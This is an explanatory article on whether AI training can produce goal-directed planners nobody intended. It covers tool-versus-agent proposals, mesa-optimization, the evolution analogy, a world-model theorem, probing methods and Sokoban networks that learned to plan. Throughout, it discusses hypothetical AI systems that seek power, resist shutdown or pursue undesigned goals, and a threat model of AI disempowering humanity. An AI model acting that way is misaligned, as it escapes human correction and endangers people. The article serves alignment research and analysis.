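# Can training produce goal-directed AI that nobody set out to build?

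## What the claim says and which reply it is meant to answer

In the debate over the risks of advanced AI, emergent agency is goal-directed planning that training produces in a system whose developers did not aim for it. LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, calls a closely related idea "implicit agency". The best-known arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe concern systems that plan. If a system pursues an objective in the world and understands its situation well enough, it could find money, computing power or protection from shutdown useful for almost any objective it might have. A system that only answers questions seems to have no use for these things. One reply to the arguments is therefore that developers can avoid the danger by building only question-answering systems. The claim about emergent agency is meant to answer that reply. If the claim is right, developers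 could set out to make a tool and get a planner, possibly without noticing.

### The proposal to build tools

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) contains an early and influential version of the reply that the dangers of goal-directed AI are easy to avoid. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his main objections was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents.

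His example of a tool is Google Maps. The software considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky described the general difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs, which both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows the user a summary of the best action, its probable effects along the way, and the other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could build a tool instead of an agent wherever the calculation is a distinct step in the code, as he believed it was in most or all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers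 with their scores. In his view, a tool has no wants, and so no reason to trick anyone. He distinguished it from an "oracle", an AI that does have goals and that people try to keep in a box.

A tool, as Karnofsky describes it, can do a good deal of planning. Google Maps searches through possible courses of action and ranks them, which is most of what a planner does. It is a tool because the ranking helps the user choose and does not determine what the software does next. So finding a search process inside an AI system would not by itself show that the system is an agent in Karnofsky's sense. It would matter a great deal whether the system was searching over the user's options or its own outputs, and what goal the search served.

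The proposal also requires that programmers be able to separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky found it intuitive that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any out, but he said he was not highly confident of this, and he granted that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool mode. The objections he answered at length concerned software that rewrites itself, the need to collect data, and people racing one another for power. He came closest to discussing emergent agency when he addressed a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who had written that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky judged the passage vague, and Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. In 2012 it was reasonable to picture a program whose steps somebody had written, but nobody writes the steps that a large neural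 network goes through, so it is much harder to check whether its calculation can be separated from its execution.

### What counts as planning

Testing whether training produces planners requires a definition of a planner that includes some systems and excludes others. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a usable one. The report examines a six-step argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability of that outcome at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

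Carlsmith uses the term "agentic planning" for what a system does when it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve some objective, and then carries them out. His example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes rate well by certain criteria. To qualify, a machine must do something close enough to this that an observer could predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner, but it need not run a textbook search algorithm.

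MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, counts as goal-directed. Thermostats and forest fires do not, although both bring about a particular kind of outcome fairly reliably. Merely generating a plan is not enough either. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not choose its words to promote an objective of its own. Carlsmith was unsure about other cases. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not tell whether anything inside it represented the long-term consequences of its moves. He thought the same uncertainty would apply to a system like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, because its output need not reveal how the system produced it.

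Carlsmith's definition is undemanding in some respects. A planner's objectives can be short-lived, can vary with circumstances, and need not appear anywhere in the system as an explicit formula. It may plan only some of the time, or plan only how to distribute its own internal resources. A system that can only answer questions can still be an agentic planner if it selects its answers to further some objective. Restricting a system to giving advice limits its opportunities but doesn't determine how it picks the advice, so the definition doesn't separate systems that advise from systems that act, as a buyer of tools would.

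In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith further distinguished the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives, since a language model might be able to plan but produce its output in some other way. He also required coherence, meaning that the system sticks to its plan long enough to carry it out, and a time horizon long enough for acquiring power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have little use for extra computing power, even if it could steal some.

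The second thing that makes planning dangerous on this account is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to prevent people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, fails this test because it models only the game. A language model might answer both questions well, but it would still lack strategic awareness in this sense unless it used that knowledge to make plans.

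### Three reasons to expect planners, and where the claim sits among them

Carlsmith gives three reasons to think AI development will move towards systems that plan with strategic awareness.

The most obvious reason is usefulness. Running experiments, selling products and winning elections all require working out what different actions would lead to, with little room for trial and error. Even a system that only predicts events might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of thought to follow. As a caution against his own argument, Carlsmith notes that people have often concluded that machines will need some ability for a task because humans use it, and his impression is that such predictions have a quite poor record.

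His next reason concerns available techniques. Perhaps a given job needs no planner, but the most efficient way to automate many jobs at once is to train a general planner and adapt it to each. Training on huge quantities of internet text also seems likely to teach a system about its strategic situation.

The remaining reason, the one at issue here, is that planning and strategic awareness might arise as by-products of sophistication, whether or not anyone wants them. Carlsmith describes three forms this could take.

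- Developers optimise a system for a task that does not look like an agent's task, such as predicting strings of text, and the internal computation that results makes and executes plans. The developers may not expect this, and may be unable to tell that it has happened.
- A system learns one body of information and infers from it something strategically important that its developers never foresaw it could work out.
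- Several modules, none of them an agent, interact in unanticipated ways, and the whole behaves like one.

The last of these is easy to confuse with a toy example that Carlsmith gives elsewhere in the report. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company might combine one system that generates plans, one that predicts their effect on earnings, one that predicts whether human judges would call them legal and ethical, and one that divides them into sub-tasks. The combined system tries to raise the company's earnings, although none of its components does. But the company assembled it for that purpose, whereas the by-product form requires a combination whose agency no one planned.

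Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would find it substantially comforting if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. He notes that the by-product argument partly depends on that judgement. Training can favour planning only where planning improves the score, so the more useful planning is in general, the more often we should expect training to produce it by accident. But where planning is plainly useful, companies can build it deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes AI agents that developers design to pursue goals by giving a model memory, a web browser and other tools, and software that connects them. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that existing agents already meet many of his conditions and that companies are aiming for the rest of what makes a good assistant or employee.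 He also repeats that agency could arise in a system trained only to predict the next piece of text.

Emergent agency therefore matters in fewer cases than its place in the debate might suggest. People are deliberately building planners, so it adds little to a forecast that planners will exist. It matters when a developer, or a whole society, has decided against building agents and wants to know whether training could produce them anyway. Karnofsky had this case in mind.

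### Four levels of the claim

"Training can produce agency by accident" could mean any of several things, some of them close to mundane.

- *Planning within one task.* While playing a game or writing a passage, the system works out something about what lies ahead and uses it to choose what to do now. When the task ends, so does the plan.
- *Goals that carry across tasks.* The system tends to bring about the same kind of outcome in many different settings, including settings where nobody asked for it.
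- *Planning with strategic awareness.* The system's plans take account of what power, resources or shutdown would mean for its objectives.
- *Undesigned goals that conflict with what people want.* The system pursues something its developers did not choose and would object to.

These four properties need not develop in order, and a system can have some without the others. A network in a simple maze could pursue the wrong goal without representing humans at all. Another system could plan with full strategic awareness for an afternoon on an assigned task and carry no goal over to the next one. The argument for catastrophe requires all four properties in the same system, together with enough capability to act on them. Evidence of planning within one task raises the probability of the other properties, but people can reasonably disagree about how much.

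A second distinction, independent of the levels, is between planning that nobody designed and a goal that nobody designed. MuZero's developers designed both, since they built in a planning procedure and gave the program the goal of winning. If they instead trained a network to win without giving it any way to plan, and it learned to look ahead, the planning would be undesigned but the goal would still be the one they chose. A company may also build an agent on purpose and find it pursuing an aim that the company never specified, in which case the goal is undesigned. The tool proposal faces the most serious problem if both are undesigned, because a system meant only to inform people would then be planning for an outcome nobody chose.

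Recognising an undesigned goal takes some care. Carlsmith imagines an AI that is supposed to make money on the stock market but loses money instead. If it was trying to make money and misjudged a share price, the problem is a lack of competence. He uses "misalignment" to mean unintended behaviour that comes from the system's objectives, in which the system does the unwanted thing competently. He compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. He admits that he has no rigorous method for telling the two kinds of failure apart in every case, which is a real limitation when applying the distinction to neural networks.

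### How training works, and how researchers look inside

All of this depends on how a system could acquire an ability that no one put there. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. During training an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with a standard, works out which small changes to the weights would improve the result, and makes them. The quantity that the algorithm raises or lowers, such as the prediction error, is the training signal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write of developers that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In ordinary training the signal depends on outputs, so the procedure neither requires planning nor forbids it. A network that reaches a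 good answer by looking ahead gets the same score as one that reaches it by a memorised rule.

Language models are trained in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first pretrain a model by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the task is to predict the next piece of an existing document, so the training signal doesn't reward the model for affecting the world. A model at this stage is the most natural candidate for a tool that only predicts. Developers then refine it, in part by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely. The reward may reflect human preferences, or a check on whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. It can also depend on the result of a long series of actions, as in a game, and then looking ahead may directly increase the reward.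 Researchers call reinforcement learning "model-free" if they give the system neither an explicit model of its environment nor a planning procedure, so a model-free system that plans must have learned to plan.

To find out whether one has, researchers often start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activity. They might record this activity at many moments of a game, label each moment with the move the network made five turns later, and test whether the classifier can predict the labels. If it can, information about the later move is present, but the network may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the parts of the network that corresponded to the objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the answer.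 In the middle layers, the same parts did influence the answer, though a probe could read the count from them only weakly.

Researchers can test what a probe finds with a causal intervention. They change the network's internal activity, for instance by overwriting the pattern for "go left" with the pattern for "go right", and check whether the behaviour changes as their account of the network predicts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activity into many separate features and compared those that a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the probe's features worked mainly as readouts, meaning that they carried information the probe could use but had little effect on the model's choice. Part of the problem may be how researchers fit the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by plain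 least squares read their target well but failed the intervention test. In a small network, they failed even when fitted on every possible example. Probes with a penalty on large coefficients mostly passed when the researchers chose the penalty's strength according to how well interventions worked. A probe that finds "the plan" inside a network is therefore a reason to run an intervention, but it is weak evidence of planning until someone does.

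Different kinds of evidence for emergent agency bear on different parts of the claim. Theory can establish that training would favour planners under stated assumptions, but someone still has to check whether real systems meet them. Game-playing networks allow the clearest test of learned planning, because researchers know what they left out of the design and can intervene on what the network learned instead. The reward usually supplies the goal, however, so a positive result mostly concerns undesigned planning. The same methods can reveal whether a language model looks ahead, typically within a single text. Experiments that alter the training signal can show how goals form or shift in the settings the experimenters chose. Testing for goals that carry across tasks requires measuring behaviour in many settings, and a stubborn habit and a pursued goal may still look the same from outside. Incidents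 with deployed agents can expose goals or methods that nobody intended, but developers built those systems to act, so the incidents are poor evidence that a tool would start to act. A formal proposal for a predictor without goals can show that emergent agency is avoidable in principle, if its conditions hold, but not whether anyone can meet those conditions in a useful system.

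## Theoretical arguments that training would produce planners

Training does not directly reward a network for looking ahead, so an argument that it will produce planners has to identify an indirect advantage in planning. The best-known proposal is that a network that can work out its answers may need less storage and less training than one that stores an answer for every case. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed this argument in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training would produce a learned optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on some internal objective. They called this a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below", because its search sits one level below the training algorithm's own search through possible weights.

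"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by what happens inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. A learned optimizer must search a set of options for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. The options could be plans of action, but they don't have to be. A network that internally searches for the curve that best fits some data would qualify, even though it has no plan for the world. So an argument that training would produce learned optimizers is only partly an argument that it would produce planners in Carlsmith's sense.

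### Search as a compact solution

Suppose a network must give the next move from any position in a maze with 50 positions. It could store a table of 50 moves, but a million such mazes would require 50 million. It could instead use a search routine that takes in a maze's layout, tries out routes, and returns the first step of the shortest one. The routine stays the same length however many mazes there are. If it takes up as much room as 2,000 stored moves, the table is shorter for fewer than 40 mazes and the routine is shorter for more than 40.

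Searching, however, takes computation at every move. Looking up a move might take one step, while the search might have to examine all 50 positions. Suppose training penalises slowness as well as length, and each step of computation per move counts as heavily as 1,000 stored moves. The search routine's penalty is then 52,000 units (2,000 for its length and 50,000 for its running time), and the table's penalty doesn't reach that level until there are 1,020 mazes. Penalising computation therefore raises the number of mazes needed to favour search, but at a million mazes the search routine's penalty is still far smaller than the table's. A hard limit on computation is a more serious obstacle to search, because a network that can perform only 20 steps before it must answer cannot examine 50 positions, however many mazes there are. It would have to rely on a partial search and some rules of thumb.

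A third solution is to keep one hand on the wall, which always leads to the exit eventually in a maze without loops. This rule is shorter than the search routine and needs almost no computation, so if training rewards only reaching the exit, a preference for compact solutions favours the rule. Search has an advantage if the score depends on taking a short route, or if the maze has loops that make the rule fail. An argument for search must therefore show both that memorisation takes a lot of space and that no simple rule does nearly as well, which depends on the task. Hubinger and colleagues point out that tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so a network doesn't need to search. They think chess and Go are different, because the number of positions is enormous but one general strategy, looking ahead with the help of learned heuristics, works across all of them.

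The preference for short solutions could in principle produce search even without variety. In the paper's maze example, a single maze is so long and complicated that a list of its turns would be longer than a general maze-solving program. With the numbers above, that would happen at 2,000 positions. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might then find a solver for all mazes after seeing only one.

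### Where to spend the effort of selection

Hubinger and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of the effort of training rather than the length of the result. They measure selection in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Guaranteeing a given level of performance takes a certain number of bits, which can come from the training algorithm choosing among networks or from the trained network choosing among actions.

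Let P be the total number of bits that training can supply, and let N be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own way of behaving. Let x be the number of bits of search that the network performs for itself in each situation, and f(x) the number of bits that training must spend to build a network capable of this. What remains after building the search goes into tuning the network's behaviour directly, and training has to spread it over all N situations. The total selection applied to each situation is therefore

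(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The last term isn't divided by N, because the network can direct its whole search at the situation in front of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training can supply a million bits and that a ten-bit search takes 10,000 of them to build. With 100 situations, a network without search gets 10,000 bits of tuning for each, while a network with search gets 9,910 bits for each, including the ten from search, so search lowers the total. At 1,000 situations the two networks are equal. At a million, the network without search gets one bit per situation and the network with search gets almost eleven. In general, search helps once N exceeds f(x)/x, the number of training bits needed for each bit of search.

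"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications. It treats situations as having nothing in common, so tuning for one doesn't help with another. Real situations overlap a great deal, which is why networks generalise at all, and overlap makes ready-made rules easier to learn. The model also assumes that building a search routine takes about as much tuning however varied the environment is. And x has a ceiling, since a network can do only so much computation before it acts. The model supports the claim that more variety favours search, other things being equal. It can't predict how much variety would make a particular network start to search, because nobody knows f.

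### What would help or hinder it

Training may not find search even where search would score best, because each small change to the weights has to help, or at least not hurt much. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. If the network needs a large part of a search routine before its score improves, training could settle on rules of thumb and stay there. Arguments based on how rare dangerous systems are among possible ones face the same difficulty, since training doesn't pick from the possible systems at random.

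Several other conditions favour learned search. A larger network can represent more kinds of algorithm. A bias towards simple solutions, whether added deliberately or built into the network's structure, favours compact algorithms such as search. Memory helps because the network can store intermediate results and use them in later steps. A penalty on computation at the time of use has the opposite effect, because it favours rules worked out during training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" speculates that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a learned optimizer. Developers could also discourage learned search by narrowing the tasks, for example by building many specialised services in place of one general system.

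One of their conditions, a need to model people, applies directly to systems that only predict. People choose their actions partly by weighing options, so a network that has to predict people may need a way to represent that process, and it might reuse it to make choices of its own. Even if the task doesn't mention people, modelling them could help the network predict data they produced, which includes nearly all the text used to pretrain language models.

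Pretraining meets several of the conditions, because the documents are extremely varied, the networks are large, and people wrote the text. But a network has a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it predicts, which limits how far it can search before answering. A model that writes out its reasoning can get round this limit by using its earlier text as memory, although people can then read at least some of the search. The objective is another obstacle, because pretraining rewards only prediction. Any search it favours should therefore be for better predictions, which could well include working out how a sentence will end. There is much less reason to expect a search for ways to change what happens outside the text.

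Hubinger and colleagues offered theory rather than examples because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. But they suggested that a network trained to play chess well, without being given a planning procedure, would plausibly have to learn something like a search through moves. Researchers have since found game-playing networks that learned to plan in roughly this way.

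### Which objective the search would serve

In addition to its argument about undesigned planning, the paper argues that training can produce undesigned goals. A system might be trained to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn exactly the same reward, so training could not select between them. In a later maze with a blue door and some red objects, the system may head for the door, or it may navigate skilfully to a red object. In the second case, its competence has carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not.

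Human evolution is the standard example for both arguments. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants. In plants it produced fairly fixed responses, but in humans it produced brains that form plans, and those brains can do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers. Humans don't generally care how common their genes become. They care about things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sex, status and freedom from injury, and they will use birth control or stay childless for a career. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, concludes that planning may be a common result of optimising anything hard enough.

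Carlsmith suggests that evolution produced the substitute goals because our ancestors could easily respond to pain and hunger but could hardly have set out to spread genes, a concept nobody had until recently. He also describes an experiment in which Ackley and Littman evolved simple simulated creatures in a world where trees offered shelter from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. Selection did not correct the attachment at that age because it no longer affected how many offspring they had.

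Evolution is at best suggestive evidence about AI training. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and they point out an important difference. Evolution changes DNA, which has to specify a brain indirectly and in far less space than a full description would need. This limit adds pressure for compact, general methods. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, so the pressure is weaker and a large network can store many special cases.

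Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, raises a different objection. An animal learns throughout its life, in steps that add up to billions across a generation, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Only a slight change in the balance of traits carries over to the next generation. AI training has no such loss, because what the network learns stays in the weights. Pope is arguing against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly explode as human abilities did, so his objection doesn't directly rebut the claim that selection can produce planners. It does make it harder to infer from human history how training will go.

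People also have far more control than natural selection did. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that even if developers use an automated search to tune the settings of an AI's inner algorithm, people will have designed most of that algorithm and will be able to read it. This is a good answer if people write the planning algorithm, but it is weaker against planning that appears inside a network's weights, which nobody wrote. Carlsmith's version of the contrast, which covers both cases, is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that led to humans, whereas developers choose the training data and rewards and can test the results.

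*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue about how much that control is worth. One speaker predicts that the goals of the first superintelligence will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained for. The other, Simplicia, answers that experience flatly contradicts this, because developers train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time. Her evidence counts heavily against "no resemblance", but good performance in familiar conditions can't rule out a substitute goal. The system that learned to seek red things would also have looked like a success for as long as all the doors were red.

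Human evolution shows that a process with no goals of its own can produce planners that pursue goals it never selected for directly, but it doesn't show how likely this is. Natural selection acted on every lineage, and the great majority, including plants and bacteria, have not evolved anything like human planning. The existence of one species that plans is little evidence that selection often produces them, because only such a species could ask how planners arise.

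### A theorem about world models

The arguments above all rest on judgements about what training is likely to find. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any sufficiently capable agent, however it was built, must have learned one ingredient of planning, a model that predicts what actions will lead to.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and actions. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, such as "reach state A, then reach state B immediately after". A goal can have many steps in sequence and can offer alternatives. For example, a repair robot's goal might be to either fix a machine or find an engineer. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n.

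Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Here, δ is the largest shortfall allowed, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The agent can fail often at goals that are hard for any agent, but it must stay within the allowed shortfall on every goal up to depth n. The proof uses only a small selection of those goals.

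The theorem states that such an agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability in the environment. If the true probability is p, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when the goal length n is 51, and at most about 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent with a higher failure rate can still yield an accurate model if it handles long enough goals.

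The extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stuck door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and an experimenter wants to recover that figure from the agent's choices alone. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways over ten pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first action. When r is 3, a good agent bets on "more than three". As r rises, it eventually switches to "at most r". An ideal agent switches at r = 7, because the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent and the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent. The switch marks the median number of openings, which puts the probability near seven in ten. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate rougher, but using more pushes sharpens it. Repeating this for every state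 and action gives the whole model.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem shows that the result does not extend to agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve at the very next step. Their choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because they need to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

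The original proof also assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, but the resulting bound is looser and δ must be below one half. An agent that chooses between two alternatives by coin toss already gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices carry no information. Cifuentes also proved that goals with just two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise.

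The extension to hidden states implies, oddly, that an optimal agent must know the transition probabilities even in a world where every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The agent needs its knowledge only for the first choice. After that, moving at random is as good as anything else, since the agent will eventually reach the right state and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The result might not hold if the goals were about what the agent can observe, or if delay were penalized.

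The theorem shows that an agent competent at many multi-step goals has a model of its world. It gives no reason to think that a system with a model of its world will acquire goals. A program that forecasts storms, for example, may contain an excellent model of the atmosphere without controlling anything. A text predictor doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it is not in itself a policy that receives goals and acts on them. If someone instructs it to carry out long tasks and it succeeds, the theorem may apply, but that success would already have shown that the system is competent at pursuing goals.

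The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work as well on a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history as on a search routine.

The theorem undermines the hope that a system could become broadly competent at long tasks while remaining ignorant of how its world works. This matters because strategic awareness depends on such knowledge. But the bound limits absolute error, so an agent's estimates for rare events may still be badly wrong in relative terms. If shutdown were rare enough in the environment, the theorem would not imply that the agent understands it well.

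### How goal-directed a useful system has to be

Carlsmith warns about reasoning from how humans do a task to what a machine will need, and gives examples of how such reasoning could have misled people by 2021. Someone might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, which self-driving cars largely lacked, or thought that a squirrel burying nuts must be planning for winter. The warning applies most to the evolution argument, which takes the human case as its model. It doesn't apply to the theorem, which makes no reference to humans. It applies in part to the selection argument, whose arithmetic doesn't depend on humans but whose users have to judge that a given task has no adequate shortcut. People have often judged this wrongly. Someone who solves mazes by looking ahead, for example, could easily overlook the wall-following rule.

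Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that even if training favours systems that bring about particular outcomes, those systems might be goal-directed in a much weaker way than the argument for catastrophe requires. At one extreme is a utility maximizer, which ranks every possible outcome consistently and always does whatever scores best. No physical system can fully do this because the computation is intractable, so Grace calls anything that only pushes towards some outcome a pseudo-agent. Her scale runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also operates the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

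Grace places what she calls weak pseudo-agents near the bottom of the scale. Her example is a robot that tidies a house using a vast number of reflexes, such as moving north if it is in the hallway, or raising its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen and they are by its legs. It could keep the house tidy quite reliably, but it would not look for new and strange ways to make the house tidier, and nothing in it would push it to become a more consistent agent. Grace guessed that the machine learning of the time produced something closer to this robot than to a maximizer. She also doubts that buyers would want systems at the far end of the scale, because employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

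She is similarly cautious about coherence arguments, which hold that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to repair them and so will drift towards maximizing something. A system that prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples could adjust one of these preferences and end up just as inconsistent as before. More generally, she argues that all such pressures have a finite strength and that disaster requires a particular degree of goal-directedness. Nobody has measured either, so identifying a pressure towards goal-directedness doesn't show that it is strong enough to lead to disaster.

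The maze arithmetic partly answers Grace's argument. A robot made of reflexes is a table of stored responses, and the table grows with every new house, piece of furniture and kind of mess. If developers want one system to cope with all of these, the table will take a lot of memory. Varied training is therefore unlikely to produce a pure reflex robot, but it could still produce a system with a moderate number of general rules, which may be all the argument needs. Carlsmith adds that the contrast between reflexes and planning is less clear than it looks. All complex thought consists of simpler steps, many of which are "if-then" rules, so a system that contains such rules may still be planning.

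Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already addresses some of Grace's objections and that a slightly different version of the argument for catastrophe avoids the others. On goal-directedness, the argument can be made without assuming utility maximization, since Carlsmith's definition of a planner never required it. Grace describes a future in which AI systems try to make Walmart profitable, draw up strategic plans and forecast the market, but never attempt anything extreme. Those systems would be agentic planners in Carlsmith's sense, and probably strategically aware. So she and Carlsmith disagree largely about what such planners would do.

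Carlsmith is not fully confident on that point. He lists it among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead, because someone could use a loose notion of planning to argue that planners are likely and a much stricter one to argue that planners will seek power. His best evidence that the loose notion is enough comes from humans, who are far from the top of Grace's scale. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, a weakly goal-directed system may not pursue power while it is hard to get but take it once it becomes easy, so its record in ordinary conditions would be a poor guide to what it would do then. Grace grants that humans are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. The selection argument gives no estimate of how far up her scale training would take a system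 that people intended only to make predictions.

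## Game-playing networks that learned to plan

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network might have to learn something like search in order to play a game well. Researchers have tested this idea most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

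A greedy player who always takes the nearest reward will often fail. Suppose a box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target takes one move and earns a reward, but it blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the second box. To solve the level, the player has to push the first box out of the way, then push the second box onto its target before returning to the first.

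### A network that played as if it planned

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether a network could learn to solve such puzzles without a built-in planning procedure. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for moving a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for moving a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

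The design is called DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". A ConvLSTM is a standard layer whose memory is laid out like an image, so this network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. In the main version, the network runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries its memory over to the next move. The design doesn't include the rules of Sokoban or a procedure for trying out moves.

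Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, while the best design with a built-in planning structure solved 84 per cent. With seven boxes instead of four, the network's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent. To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept updating its memory, and it then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

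These results suggest planning, but other mechanisms could produce them. A network whose memory starts out blank might simply need a few steps to warm up. To rule out such explanations, researchers had to find the plan inside the network and show that the network used it.

### Finding the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) attempted this with a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

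The researchers first had to guess what a plan would look like. Because a move in Sokoban affects only nearby squares, they guessed that the network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will step onto it later in the level, and the direction in which the player will push a box off it. Each fact could be one of four directions or "never". A plan would then resemble a map covered in arrows, some tracing the player's route and others tracing the routes of the boxes. The researchers could fill in the correct arrows only after the network had finished a level, so a probe that reads them early in the level is predicting how the network will play.

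The probes were very simple, and each received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. On new levels, probes of the middle layer predicted the directions of future box pushes with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93. (An F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board itself instead of the network's memory. It scored zero for three of the four directions. This baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about future pushes there. When the probes received a three-by-three patch of squares, the baseline rose to about 0.4 and the probe of the network's memory to about 0.93. The network had therefore computed much more about its future pushes than a simple probe could extract from the nearby squares.

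The researchers then drew the arrows at successive moments to see how plans formed. In one level built for this purpose, the first arrows traced a push down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. After more passes through the layers, the arrows traced a longer route that worked. In other levels, arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, along several routes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a path from both ends until the two halves meet. When the network stood still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the arrows matched its later actions more closely.

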